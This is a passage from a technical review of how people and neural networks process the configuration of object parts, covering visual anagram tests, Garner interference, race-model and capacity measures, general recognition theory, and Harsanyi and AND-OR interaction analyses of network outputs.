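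People did worse on both the fragmented and the Frankenstein silhouettes than on whole ones. Networks did worse on the fragmented silhouettes but as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on the originals. The network result held for conventional convolutional networks, a network with recurrent connections, a ResNet trained on repainted images to favour shape, and vision transformers. Both people and networks did worse when the silhouettes were upside down. People's performance dropped less on the Frankenstein silhouettes than on the originals, presumably because the configuration was already broken, while networks' performance dropped equally on both.

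The Frankenstein result suggests that the networks were reacting to the new straight edges along the cut in the fragmented silhouettes. If Baker and Elder had tested only those silhouettes, the networks would have seemed sensitive to configuration.

Jarvers and Neumann object to the test as a whole because networks trained on photographs might use configuration in photographs but fall back on local cues when given a black shape. Mirroring half of an animal also changes little if the animal is nearly symmetrical. The result was still consistent across the networks tested in 2022, which makes it puzzling that some transformers tested since then are highly sensitive to configuration.

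### Visual anagrams

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) avoided silhouettes and made both arrangements meaningful in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They made pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier can't get both right if it only recognises individual pieces and ignores their positions.

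Doshi and colleagues generated the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once treating the canvas as a picture of the first animal and once treating the rearranged canvas as a picture of the second. They put the second estimate back into the original order, combined it with the first, and used the result to remove some of the noise from the canvas. Each piece therefore came to fit both animals. The finished canvas is 256 pixels wide, and each piece is 64 pixels wide. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so texture provides little information about the animal. Nine animals make 72 ordered pairs of different animals, and the main test used 72 image pairs.

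The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the classifier names both animals correctly:

CSS = (pairs with both images right) / (all pairs)

For each animal, Doshi and colleagues took the highest logit among its ImageNet classes, such as the different breeds of cat. They counted the animal with the highest value as the answer. The table shows why they scored pairs instead of single images.

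| Imaginary classifier | Single images right | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both arrangements | up to 50% | 0% |
| Guesses among nine animals | 11% | 1.2% |
| Right on half the images, with independent errors | 50% | 25% |

A classifier that ignores arrangement can get half the single images right but never both images in a pair. As the last row shows, a network that uses arrangement but often fails to recognise painted animals also gets a modest score, so a low score alone does not prove that a network ignores arrangement. Doshi and colleagues respond that even low-scoring networks recognise single images from the set.

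They tested 86 trained networks, and the scores ranged from near chance to almost the level of people, who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. The best networks were vision transformers that had learned either from images without labels or from images with captions. Accuracy on ImageNet, here the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is right, did not predict the score well:

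| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on photographs, yet SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right. The test has only 72 pairs, so each one counts for 1.4 percentage points, but a set of 1,440 pairs gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.99 across networks.

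Shape bias was a moderate predictor, with a correlation of 0.64. Doshi and colleagues also examined three methods that raise shape bias: training on repainted images, training on images altered to fool the network, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. A network can therefore come to rely more on shape than on texture without getting better at using the arrangement of parts.

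To see how transformers solve the task, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention. DINOv2-B/14 divides an image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only on patches farther away. The class token, which summarises the image for the classifier, could always draw on every patch. Limiting patches to their neighbours sharply lowered the score, especially in the middle layers, while excluding the neighbours made little difference. ViT-B/16, which scored lower, depended less on distant patches.

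This is also evidence against a sum of detectors tied to places. The class token could still collect evidence from every patch and its position, yet the score fell when distant patches could not influence each other. However, a patch has only 12 others within two steps, so blocking distant patches removes about 95 per cent of the patches it could draw on, while blocking nearby ones removes about 5 per cent. The weaker effect in ViT-B/16 suggests that the amount removed is not the whole explanation. Each anagram piece is also more than four patches wide, so blocking distant patches cut links within pieces as well as between them. The result shows that the network needs exchanges over more than about 28 pixels, but not that these must run between pieces.

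Internal responses showed a similar pattern. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer trained on captions, early layers responded most similarly to images that shared pieces. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer mattered, and responses were most similar for images of the same animal. In ResNet-50, images that shared pieces produced the most similar responses throughout the network.

### Training on arrangement alone

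Most networks in the anagram test had learned from photographs, where configuration is one cue among many. Experiments that make configuration the only useful cue can show whether a network can learn it. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, trained networks to identify figures composed of letters, where either the local features or their arrangement identified the figure. Networks that learned the arrangement performed better on figures that were rotated, resized or made from new local features. When both cues were available, the networks relied mainly on arrangement.

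Malhotra and colleagues found the reverse preference in ResNet-50. Their network was already trained on ImageNet, whereas Jang, Sinha and Boix started with an untrained network and used different images. Sensitivity to arrangement emerged in later layers, without recurrent connections, and the findings extended to images of faces.

In *Face-like holistic Processing in Non-Face Stimuli*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed tasks that additive pooling can't solve. People and networks sorted pentagons containing symbols into two groups. In one task, the symbols were always the same and two distances between them varied. Pentagons in group 1 had two large distances or two small ones, and those in group 2 had one of each. Additive pooling gets at most 75 per cent right, as with the crossed classes of striped and dotted balls and boxes.

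In another task, Zeng and colleagues divided the six possible orders of three symbols into two groups, so that each symbol appeared once in each place within each group. An additive classifier scores an order by summing w(s, j), the evidence from symbol s in place j, over its three symbols. In both groups, the scores of the three orders add up to the sum of all nine values of w. Because the totals are equal, no cut-off can separate the groups, and an additive classifier can sort at most five of the six orders correctly. Adding the outputs of single-symbol detectors therefore cannot solve the task, even if each detector is tied to a particular place.

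People who passed the training sorted about 95 per cent of the figures correctly in both tasks. The networks, ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, reached more than 95 per cent on their training images. This is good evidence that a standard convolutional network can process positions jointly when the labels require it, but weaker evidence that it learns a general rule about distances or order. The training and test images were copies of the same few figures with different pixel noise, so a network could have memorised the figures.

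Zeng and colleagues then turned the figures upside down, misaligned their parts, showed only some of the parts, or replaced a symbol. All four changes slowed people in both arrangement tasks, but none reliably slowed them in a control task where the symbols' identities defined the groups. In networks trained on arrangement, all four changes lowered the probability of the correct group. Inversion and misalignment reduced performance less in networks trained on identities, and these networks improved when symbols were missing or replaced.

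Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that relying on configuration causes face-like effects. But the changes disturb the distances and positions that define the groups in the arrangement tasks, so anyone who relies on those cues should do worse. In the composite face test, by contrast, the top half still contains everything needed for the answer.

The control also differs in that each figure contained two symbols from its own group and one from the other, so counting the symbols from each group is enough to classify it. The arrangement tasks required conjunctive processing and the control did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of arrangement from that of conjunction. A fairer control would define each group by two pairs of symbols, so that no single symbol is evidence for either group.

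### Architecture or task

In these experiments, whether networks with the same architecture became sensitive to arrangement depended on their training task. Zeng and colleagues' ResNets differed only in that task, and Akbari and Dobs found a composite effect for faces in VGG-16 only after training on faces. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that Inception and ResNet, two quite different architectures, both detected changes in the configuration of a face after training on faces.

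Architecture still matters, since a BagNet can't compare distant parts however it is trained. Doshi and colleagues also tested ViT-B/16 with different ways of encoding patch positions. The standard version, which learns a code for each absolute position, scored 23.6 per cent, while versions that encode relative positions scored between 39 and 53 per cent.

It is less clear which kind of training on photographs helps. Doshi and colleagues credit objectives that make a network produce matching representations of a small crop and the whole image, as in DINOv2, or of an image and its caption. But the networks they compared also differed in the number and kind of training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

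### New edges and medium-sized detectors

Moving the pieces changes the pattern where they meet, even when the experimenter keeps every piece. In the rearranged ball, stripes that once continued across a cut may now stop there, and a small detector at the join can respond to this change without any information about the whole ball. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they record neurons' responses to scrambled objects.

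One remedy is to cut an object at its natural boundaries. *Age-Related Changes in Perirhinal Cortex Sensitivity to Configuration and Part Familiarity*, a study of how familiar silhouettes affect the brain, uses figures divided where the outline bends inwards most sharply, such as at the neck of a lamp. This keeps the parts recognisable but does not remove the joins.

Visual anagrams partly solve the problem because both arrangements are coherent pictures, so neither has more artificial edges. The joins still differ, and a network might recognise the wolf from them. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose patches can straddle a join but are at most 33 pixels wide. The three versions got one, two and four of the 72 pairs right, which is near chance. Small features at the joins are therefore not enough to recognise the pictures, at least for networks of this kind.

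The BagNet test does not rule out medium-sized detectors. A detector 100 pixels wide could take in a whole piece and the adjoining edges of its neighbours. Such a detector could recognise an elephant's trunk attached to a head. A classifier could then add up the outputs of several such detectors and get both pictures right without using the arrangement of the whole animal. Testing a series of networks with ever larger patches would show how much of the image a detector needs. Repeating the attention test with distances greater than the width of a piece would also help.

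An earlier study did vary the size of the pieces. In *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) cut photographs into grids, shuffled the patches and measured how much the responses of 92 networks changed. They scored each network by subtracting its tolerance of this scrambling from its tolerance of shifting, rotating and resizing, which leave the configuration intact. A perfect score is 1. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted images raised its score only from 0.242 to 0.250, despite the large rise in shape bias.

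The networks were too tolerant of scrambling, particularly when the patches were large, as one would expect if they relied on detectors that fit inside a large patch. The edges that scrambling adds can't easily explain this result, because they should make responses to scrambled images differ more. In general, such edges can make a network look sensitive to configuration when it isn't, but they are unlikely to hide a real sensitivity.

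Medium-sized detectors also complicate the distinction between joint and separate processing. *How Configural Is the Configural Superiority Effect* explains that psychologists call properties that arise from the arrangement of parts emergent features. Closure is an example, since four arcs make a closed outline only when they are in the right places. A detector for a trunk attached to a head processes those two parts jointly, but the classifier may then add its output to that of a detector for legs under a body. Such a network is conjunctive within each region and additive between regions, and a test that moves whole pieces can't show where one kind of processing changes to the other.

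## Speeded classification and redundant-cue experiments

People rarely make mistakes when they sort clear pictures of balls and boxes, so psychologists measure how long they take. Suppose someone presses one key for balls and another for boxes. In one block of trials every object is striped, and in another some are striped and some are dotted. A person who can attend to the outline alone should be equally fast in both blocks.

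### Garner's filtering task

The psychologist Wendell Garner and his colleague Felfoldy turned this idea into a standard procedure in 1970. People sort objects by one dimension, such as outline, and ignore another, such as texture. The procedure compares three kinds of block:

| Block | Objects to sort into balls and boxes | Separable dimensions | Integral dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Striped balls, striped boxes | reference speed | reference speed |
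| Filtering | Striped and dotted balls, striped and dotted boxes | no change | slower |
| Correlated | Striped balls, dotted boxes | no change | faster |

The slowdown in the filtering block is called Garner interference. It shows that two dimensions are integral, meaning people can't ignore one while judging the other. If there is no slowdown, the dimensions are separable.

Burns (2014), in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, describes the classic examples of integral and separable dimensions. When Garner and Felfoldy varied the brightness and saturation of a single colour chip, people were slower in the filtering block and faster in the correlated one, whichever dimension they sorted by, so the dimensions were integral. When brightness varied in one chip and saturation in another, the three blocks did not differ reliably, so the same dimensions were separable.

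*Discriminability effect on Garner interference* reports that twelve people took 579 milliseconds to sort faces by identity when the expression stayed the same and 620 when it varied, a slowdown of 41 milliseconds. Sorting by expression took 529 milliseconds when identity stayed the same and 545 when it varied, a smaller but still reliable slowdown of 16 milliseconds. People judged expression faster than identity, so the asymmetry may arise partly because they have already registered the expression by the time they recognise the face.

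Interference does not always come with a gain in the correlated block. Pomerantz and Garner (1973) used pairs of parentheses, each of which could face either way, and found interference but no gain. People were fastest when one of the pairs they had to tell apart was closed, so they were probably responding to closure, an emergent feature, and not to either parenthesis. Amishav and Kimchi (2010) found another mixed pattern in upright faces. Changes in the spacing of the features slowed judgements of the features, and changes in the features slowed judgements of their spacing, but changes in the mouth did not slow judgements of the eyes. People may therefore process parts together with their arrangement without processing every pair of parts jointly.

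The basic comparison is flawed because the filtering block contains four different objects and the baseline only two, so the greater variety could itself slow people down. Niv, Moran and Algom tested this explanation in two experiments and rejected it, concluding that variation in the irrelevant dimension causes the interference. If so, more irrelevant variation should cause more interference. But when Burns also varied a second irrelevant dimension, people often performed better, both with colour patches and with faces. None of the existing models predicted this.

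Burns also points out that models with independent dimensions can produce Garner's results. For example, two separate detectors that share a limited supply of attention will slow each other down. Garner did not want to rest the distinction on one test, and Algom and Fitousi, in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit him with a set of converging tests. One of these looks at how people judge similarity. Suppose two objects differ by 3 units on one dimension and 4 on another. The dimensions count as separable if people treat the overall difference as 3 + 4 = 7, and as integral if they treat it as √(3² + 4²) = 5.

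### Redundant targets and the race model inequality

Unlike Garner's task, where the second feature is irrelevant, a redundant-target task lets people respond to either feature. For example, they might press a key whenever they see stripes, a round outline or both. They are usually faster when both are present, but separate detectors would also produce this speedup. If two detectors race and the first to finish triggers the response, one will often be fast when the other is slow. *Effects of Aging and Distractors on Detection of Redundant Visual Targets* warns that younger and older adults could show the same gain in average speed through completely different mechanisms.

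Miller (1982) worked out how large the gain from a race can be. The tutorial *Redundant signals effect* sets out the derivation. Let D_A and D_B be the times that the stripe detector and the outline detector take when both features are present. In a race, the detection time is the smaller of the two:

T = min(D_A, D_B)

Detection has therefore happened by time t if at least one detector has finished by then. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

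P(T ≤ t, both) ≤ P(D_A ≤ t, both) + P(D_B ≤ t, both)

Nobody can observe the two times on the right separately while both features are present. The derivation therefore assumes context invariance, which means that adding an outline does not change how fast the stripe detector works, and adding stripes does not change the speed of the outline detector. The times measured with one feature alone can then take their place:

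P(T ≤ t, both) ≤ P(T ≤ t, A) + P(T ≤ t, B)

Suppose people have responded within 300 milliseconds to 20 per cent of images with stripes alone and 15 per cent of images with a round outline alone. Under a race model, they can have responded to at most 35 per cent of images with both features by then, so a response rate of 42 per cent would violate the inequality. The test works only for fairly fast responses, because later the two percentages add up to more than 100 and no response rate can exceed their sum.

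The inequality does not require the two detectors to be independent. If they are independent, the prediction is more exact: 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.32. Ghosh and Butler (2026) use this stricter version in the example code for *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, but the tutorial *Redundant signals effect* advises against it. The tutorial's advice is better if the aim is to rule out every race, because someone who attends to texture on some trials and outline on others makes one detector fast when the other is slow, and could reach 34 per cent with separate decisions.

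Lucky guesses cause a different problem. If people guess within 300 milliseconds on about 5 per cent of trials, guessing adds roughly 0.05 to the left side of the inequality and 0.10 to the right, which can hide a violation. The remedy is to include trials with neither feature and subtract their response rate from each of the other three. The inequality then becomes

P(T ≤ t, both) + P(T ≤ t, neither) ≤ P(T ≤ t, A) + P(T ≤ t, B)

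In other words, the interaction contrast of the four response rates must not be positive.

### What a violation rules out

A violation rules out a race between context-invariant detectors, but it doesn't prove that anything detects the conjunction. A single detector that only adds the evidence from both features can also produce one. Suppose it responds once it has collected 30 units of evidence, and stripes and a round outline each supply one unit every 10 milliseconds. Either feature alone triggers a response after 300 milliseconds, and both together after 150. At 200 milliseconds the race limit is zero, because neither feature alone has triggered a response, yet the detector has already responded to every image with both. Miller's alternative to the race, coactivation, was a sum of this kind.

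Additive models can also describe real behaviour well. Ghosh and Butler cite an experiment by Coen and colleagues (2023), who trained mice to locate a source of light and sound. An additive model accounted well for the animals' choices and neural activity, and there was little evidence that interaction terms improved it.

Conjunction detectors could also make responses faster than a race model predicts. *Primary visual cortex as a saliency map* (2014) considers searches for an item that is unique in both colour and orientation. People would find the item faster than the race model predicts if neurons in the primary visual cortex responded more to both features together than to the more effective of the two. Response times alone can't show whether such neurons or summed signals from separate detectors caused the speedup.

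Context invariance can also fail. In *An Interactive Race Model of Divided Attention*, Mordkoff and Yantis (1991) proposed a race in which people still decide about each object separately, but what they see in one place can speed up or slow down the decision about another. This can happen when the experimenter's choice of displays makes one object a clue to the other. Their model explained the gains from targets in two separate objects. In *Dividing attention between color and shape* (1993), they found evidence of coactivation when people instead had to watch for a colour and a shape.

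### Capacity and the factorial method

Miller's test gives a yes or no at each moment. Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed a measure of how far performance departs from an independent race. Let S(t) be the proportion of trials without a response by time t, and let H(t) = −ln S(t). In an independent race neither detector has finished with probability S_A(t) × S_B(t), so the H values add up. The capacity coefficient compares the observed value with this sum:

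C(t) = H_both(t) / [H_A(t) + H_B(t)]

In the example above, H is 0.223 for stripes, 0.163 for the outline and 0.545 for both, so C = 0.545 / 0.386, or about 1.41. *A new perspective on binaural integration using response time methodology* explains how to interpret C. When C is 1, each detector works as fast as it would alone. When C is below 1, adding a second feature slows the processing of the first, and a value of 1/2 fits detectors that work one after the other or share a fixed capacity equally. When C is above 1, the combination is processed faster than in an independent race, as happens with additive pooling or with detectors that speed each other up.

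The coefficient depends on the task as well as the features. *Capacity and architecture of emotional face-ensemble coding* reports values mostly below 0.5 for groups of happy or angry faces, which suggests that the faces interfered with each other or that people examined them one at a time. When people had to judge the average emotion of the group, it reports values above 1.

Townsend and Nozawa's factorial method also varies how easy each feature is to detect. Besides the single-feature trials, people see all four combinations of faint or bold stripes with a faint or bold outline. The researcher then computes a contrast of the proportions still without a response:

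SIC(t) = S(faint, faint) − S(faint, bold) − S(bold, faint) + S(bold, bold)

SIC stands for survivor interaction contrast. Suppose that at 300 milliseconds each detector is still processing 60 per cent of faint features and 20 per cent of bold ones. In an independent race, a trial is unfinished only if both detectors are, so the contrast is 0.36 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. If the response has to wait for both detectors, the four proportions of unfinished trials are 0.84, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.36, and the contrast is −0.16.

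| Process | SIC over time | Total area |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, first to finish responds | positive | positive |
| Simultaneous, both must finish | negative | negative |
| One after the other, first to finish responds | zero | zero |
| One after the other, both must finish | negative, then positive | zero |
| Evidence summed in one channel | briefly negative, then more strongly positive | positive |

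These predictions assume that the detectors are independent and that bolder stripes speed up only the stripe detector. *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs* computes the contrast from finished trials instead of unfinished ones, which reverses its sign. *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups* applies the method to grouping items by nearness and by similarity, and concludes that people process the two kinds of group one after the other.

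The factorial method can therefore distinguish a sum from several kinds of separate processing, which Miller's inequality alone can't do. But the table has no row for a product of two features. A detector that multiplies evidence as it arrives would also use a single channel, so a summed pattern doesn't prove strict additivity.

### Perception and decision

Interference can arise because stripes change how round an object looks, or because they change how round it has to look before people call it a ball. Ashby and Townsend (1986) developed general recognition theory to distinguish these possibilities. As Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Testing separability and independence of perceptual dimensions with general recognition theory*, explain, each presentation of an object produces a point in a space whose axes are the perceived dimensions. Noise makes the point vary from trial to trial,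 so each object has a cloud of points. Decision bounds divide the space into regions, one for each response. Three kinds of separateness follow:

- Perceptual independence concerns a single object. It holds if the random variation in perceived roundness is unrelated to the random variation in perceived stripes.
- Perceptual separability compares objects. Roundness is perceptually separable from texture if striped balls and dotted balls have the same distribution of perceived roundness, and likewise for boxes.
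- Decisional separability concerns the bound. It holds if the threshold for "round" is the same whatever the perceived texture.

To test for separability, researchers show people four objects, such as striped and dotted balls and boxes, and ask them to name the exact combination. The images have to be hard to identify because the analysis relies on people's mistakes. Soto and colleagues use made-up data on happy and sad faces of men and women. The observer calls about 70 per cent of happy faces happy, whatever the gender, but also calls 37 per cent of the sad men happy and only 11 per cent of the sad women. The perceived distance between happy and sad is 0.84 standard deviations for men and 1.74 for women, so perceived emotion is not perceptually separable from gender. The threshold for calling a face happy also seems to change with gender, but the analysis returns "unknown" for decisional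 separability because it measures the threshold relative to the percepts, which may have moved as well.

A change in perception and a change in the decision threshold can produce the same responses. Suppose that perceived roundness averages −1 for boxes and 1 for balls, with a standard deviation of 1, and that people answer "ball" when it is above 0. If stripes raise perceived roundness by 0.5, people answer "ball" for 31 per cent of striped boxes and 93 per cent of striped balls. If stripes instead lower the threshold by 0.5 and leave perception unchanged, the percentages are the same. Researchers need further evidence to distinguish the two explanations, such as a task that changes the threshold without changing the images.

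In a network, an experimenter can examine the percept and the decision bound directly. The activity of a chosen layer stands in for the percept, and the weights that turn that activity into an answer define the bound. The same shift can therefore count as part of the decision if the experimenter chooses an early layer and as part of the percept if they choose a later one.

### Substitutes for reaction time in networks

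A standard image classifier performs the same operations for every image, so it has no reaction times, and it gives the same image the same scores on every trial. Garner's task has a further problem because a network that is no longer learning keeps no information about the previous image. Its score for a striped ball is the same whether the other balls are striped or dotted, so Garner interference is zero for every such network, including one that multiplies its features.

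One workable version is to train a new output layer for each block. Let x be 1 for stripes and −1 for dots, and y be 1 for balls and −1 for boxes. If the network passes on only the product xy, an output layer can sort striped balls from striped boxes perfectly, because x is always 1. When dotted objects are added, the product is 1 for both striped balls and dotted boxes, and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. If the network passes on x and y separately, adding the dotted objects does not reduce accuracy. Similarity measurements need more caution. If two objects differ by 3 on a unit that codes texture and by 4 on a separate unit that codes outline, the ordinary distance formula still gives √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the result does not show whether the dimensions are integral.

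Accuracy can replace response time in the redundant-target task. The experimenter adds enough noise to the images for the network to miss some targets. Suppose it detects stripes alone in 60 per cent of images and a round outline alone in 50 per cent. By the rule for probability summation, separate detectors with independent errors should detect 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, or 80 per cent, of the images with both features. The formula requires detection rates with few false alarms, so it does not apply to accuracy in a two-way choice, which includes lucky guesses.

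A rate above 0.8 is again compatible with additive pooling. For example, a unit might add signals of 1.75 for stripes and 1.5 for the outline, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and respond when the total exceeds 1.5. It would detect 60 per cent of the images with only stripes, 50 per cent of those with only the outline, and 96 per cent of those with both. The capacity coefficient would be about 2 if it were calculated from the proportions missed instead of the proportions still without a response.

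The prediction of 0.8 also assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If the same noise hides both features, separate decisions may detect only 0.6 of the targets, and if the detectors never fail on the same image, they detect all of them. Miller's limit, the sum of the single-feature rates, would be 1.1, which no result can exceed. Weaker features make a better test because they can bring this limit below 1. With single-feature rates of 0.20 and 0.15, separate decisions must detect between 0.20 and 0.35 of the targets, however the errors are related.

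Networks also allow a test that is impossible with people, in which an experimenter adds exactly the same noise to a striped box, a plain ball and a striped ball. If the detectors are separate and neither feature affects the other's detector (context invariance), the network can respond to the striped ball only if it also responds to at least one of the other two. A single response to the striped ball alone therefore rules out separate detectors with context invariance. But context invariance is doubtful in many networks. Transformers, for example, repeatedly rescale each token's activity by its overall spread, so adding stripes can change the response to an outline.

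Early exits provide something closer to a reaction time. The experimenter attaches a small classifier to each layer and records the first layer at which its confidence passes a threshold. The area comparisons in the table are unreliable with this measure because layers are not equal units of time, and stretching or compressing the time axis changes the areas of the positive and negative parts of the SIC, though not their order. A linear exit classifier also adds up evidence from all the units it reads, so it may violate Miller's inequality even if the layers below it contain only separate detectors.

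Recurrent networks process an image in repeated steps, so the number of steps before they settle on an answer is a more natural measure of response time. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares the time used by such a network with people's median response times to the same photographs. Among the 60 per cent of images that people answered fastest, the correlation was only 0.15. People had to find the right label and click on it, which probably added about a second to their response times. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) proposes another measure of this kind. The number of reasoning tokens a vision-language model produces could also serve as a measure.

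Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, added a decision stage to a convolutional network. The network sets the average rate at which evidence builds up for each answer, the rates vary randomly between trials, and the model gives the first answer whose evidence reaches a threshold. They fitted a separate model to each of 75 people who had played a game that involved reporting the direction of a central bird and ignoring its neighbours. On new images, the models' average response times correlated at 0.99 with people's, and the delays caused by conflicting neighbours correlated at 0.77. However, when the neighbours conflicted, people made more of their errors on fast trials, while the models made more of theirs on slow trials.

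The race in this model is between answers, which differs from a race between features because stripes and outline can both contribute to the same answer. The model's times come from fitting human data, so they are better evidence about people than about classifiers trained only on labels.

### Tests on networks so far

Few researchers have applied these methods to trained networks, and there seems to be no published test of Miller's inequality or of the full factorial method on a large image classifier. In the closest work on Garner's distinction, *A connectionist approach to processing dimensional interaction*, Tijsseling and Gluck (2002) fed images through Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation, and then into a small trained network. The model treated integral pairs of dimensions differently from separable ones, and most of the difference was already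 present in the filters' responses. Whether two dimensions are integral may therefore depend largely on the first stage of processing, before the network has learned any categories.

Tijsseling and Gluck also compared two learning tasks, filtration, in which one dimension determines the category, and condensation, in which the learner needs both dimensions. Their network resembled people on this comparison only after they added a mechanism for attending to the relevant dimension. They describe the model's abilities as limited, and its stimuli were simple figures, very unlike photographs.

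More recent network studies come from research on combining sight and sound. Ghosh and Butler review simulations of recurrent networks by Brady and Butler (2025), in which a winner-take-all competition, a linear sum and a mechanism that depends on earlier trials all reproduced the benefit of two signals. A faster response is therefore no better a guide to mechanism in a network than in a person. Ghosh and Butler also describe tasks from 2024 that directly compare additive and nonadditive strategies. In the most extreme version, only a nonadditive strategy can reliably beat chance. Networks with only two hidden units could learn tasks from this line of work.

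*Measures of multisensory integration based on dependent probability summation* (2015) extends the race limit from reaction times to the number of spikes a neuron fires. An experimenter could apply a similar limit to a network unit's activity under added noise. Since most units sum their inputs, many would probably exceed the limit without being conjunction detectors.

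## Measuring interactions between features in a network's output

An experimenter can run a network on as many altered versions of an image as the computer can process, and so can extend the interaction contrast from two features to many. Most of this research treats regions as the features because they are easy to hide, so this section starts with regions and returns to texture and outline later.

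### Harsanyi interactions

Suppose an experimenter divides an image into n regions and can hide any of them, for instance by painting them grey. Let v(T) be the network's score when only the regions in the set T are visible. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of regions S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of regions in S, known as the order of the interaction. The formula adds the score for S, subtracts the scores for subsets with one region fewer, adds those with two fewer, and so on down to the empty set. For two regions, it gives the interaction contrast. The economist John Harsanyi published the formula in 1963 in a study of bargaining, where v(T) is what the players in T can gain together.

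The table gives invented scores for a picture of a striped ball with three regions: the left edge (L), the middle (M) and the right edge (R).

| Visible regions | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| L | 0 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| L and M | 2 | 0 |
| L and R | 3 | 2 |
| M and R | 2 | 0 |
| L, M and R | 7 | 2 |

For the two edges, the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 2. For all three regions, it is 7 − 2 − 3 − 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 − (−1) = 2. The edges therefore add 2 points as a pair, and the three regions together add another 2 beyond the effects of the smaller sets.

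The last column adds up to 7, the score of the whole picture. The interactions also reproduce the score of every masked picture. With the middle hidden, the four interactions that do not involve M give −1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 3, as in the table. This always works because, when all the interactions are added, each masked picture's score is added as often as it is subtracted, leaving only the score of the whole picture.

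Harsanyi interactions can reproduce random numbers as exactly as they reproduce a network's outputs, so an exact match is no evidence about how the network processes images. The useful information is which interactions are large. Harsanyi interactions show which regions are responsible for a departure from additivity, whereas Brendel and Bethge's masking test measures only the total departure.

### AND and OR interactions

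Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has done much of the work on Harsanyi interactions in networks, interprets each interaction as an AND, because the effect I(S) is added to the score only if every region in S is visible. But a non-zero interaction does not prove that the network computes an AND. If two features can each trigger the same response separately, the network computes an OR. Its output is 0 when neither feature is present and 1 when either or both are, which gives an interaction of −1. This value only corrects for counting one response twice.

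With more regions the description gets out of hand. An OR over ten regions produces an interaction of 1 or −1 for every one of the 1,023 non-empty sets, although the rule is very simple. The group therefore added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one region in a set is visible:

h(T) = v(none) + Σ I_and(S) × [all of S visible] + Σ I_or(S) × [any of S visible]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. To find the weights, the group splits every score v(T) into two parts, calculates AND interactions from one part and OR interactions from the other, and adjusts the split to minimize the sum of the weights' absolute values.

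The last step is needed because ten regions give 1,024 scores but about twice as many weights, so many sets of weights fit equally well. For example, "x or y" can also be written as x + y − (x and y). Ignoring signs, the weights total 1 in the first description and 3 in the second, so the procedure selects the OR. It likewise selects "x and y" over x + y − (x or y). The labels AND and OR therefore depend partly on a bias toward short descriptions, which also makes the result look sparser than it would otherwise.

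### When a few interactions are enough

The group's main claim is that trained networks have few large interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved a version of this for AND interactions under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M of the n regions or words.
- On average, the score rises as more of the input becomes visible.
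- The score does not collapse when parts are hidden. If ū(m) is the average gain over the fully masked input with m parts visible, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) for every smaller number m′.

Under these conditions, the number of large interactions of each order grows roughly as n^p, much more slowly than the number of possible sets, unless positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the bound on three language models, using ten words from each sentence as the parts. They counted an interaction as large if it exceeded 5 per cent of the strongest one. Of 1,024 possible interactions, an average of 29 to 51 were large, while the bound was 184 to 293. They estimated p at about 0.9 to 1.5.

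The first condition was a weak constraint in this check, because with M set to 9 it excludes only the interaction among all ten words. The second condition held for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences. The remaining sentences also had few large interactions, 43 to 80 on average, which the theorem doesn't explain.

Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails, including random noise in the output, high-order ORs, and parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even. The crossed classes of striped and dotted balls and boxes are an example of parity with two features. If the output is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, every non-empty set S has an interaction of (−2)^(|S|−1), whose magnitude doubles with each added feature. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the tasks that most clearly require joint processing.

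Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested the AND-OR version on many more networks. They ran four convolutional networks (VGG-16 and three ResNets) on 1,000 ImageNet images, language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi families on 100 sentences, and PointNet, which classifies three-dimensional shapes, on 100 motorbikes. Each image had ten regions, each sentence ten words or phrases, and each motorbike nine parts.

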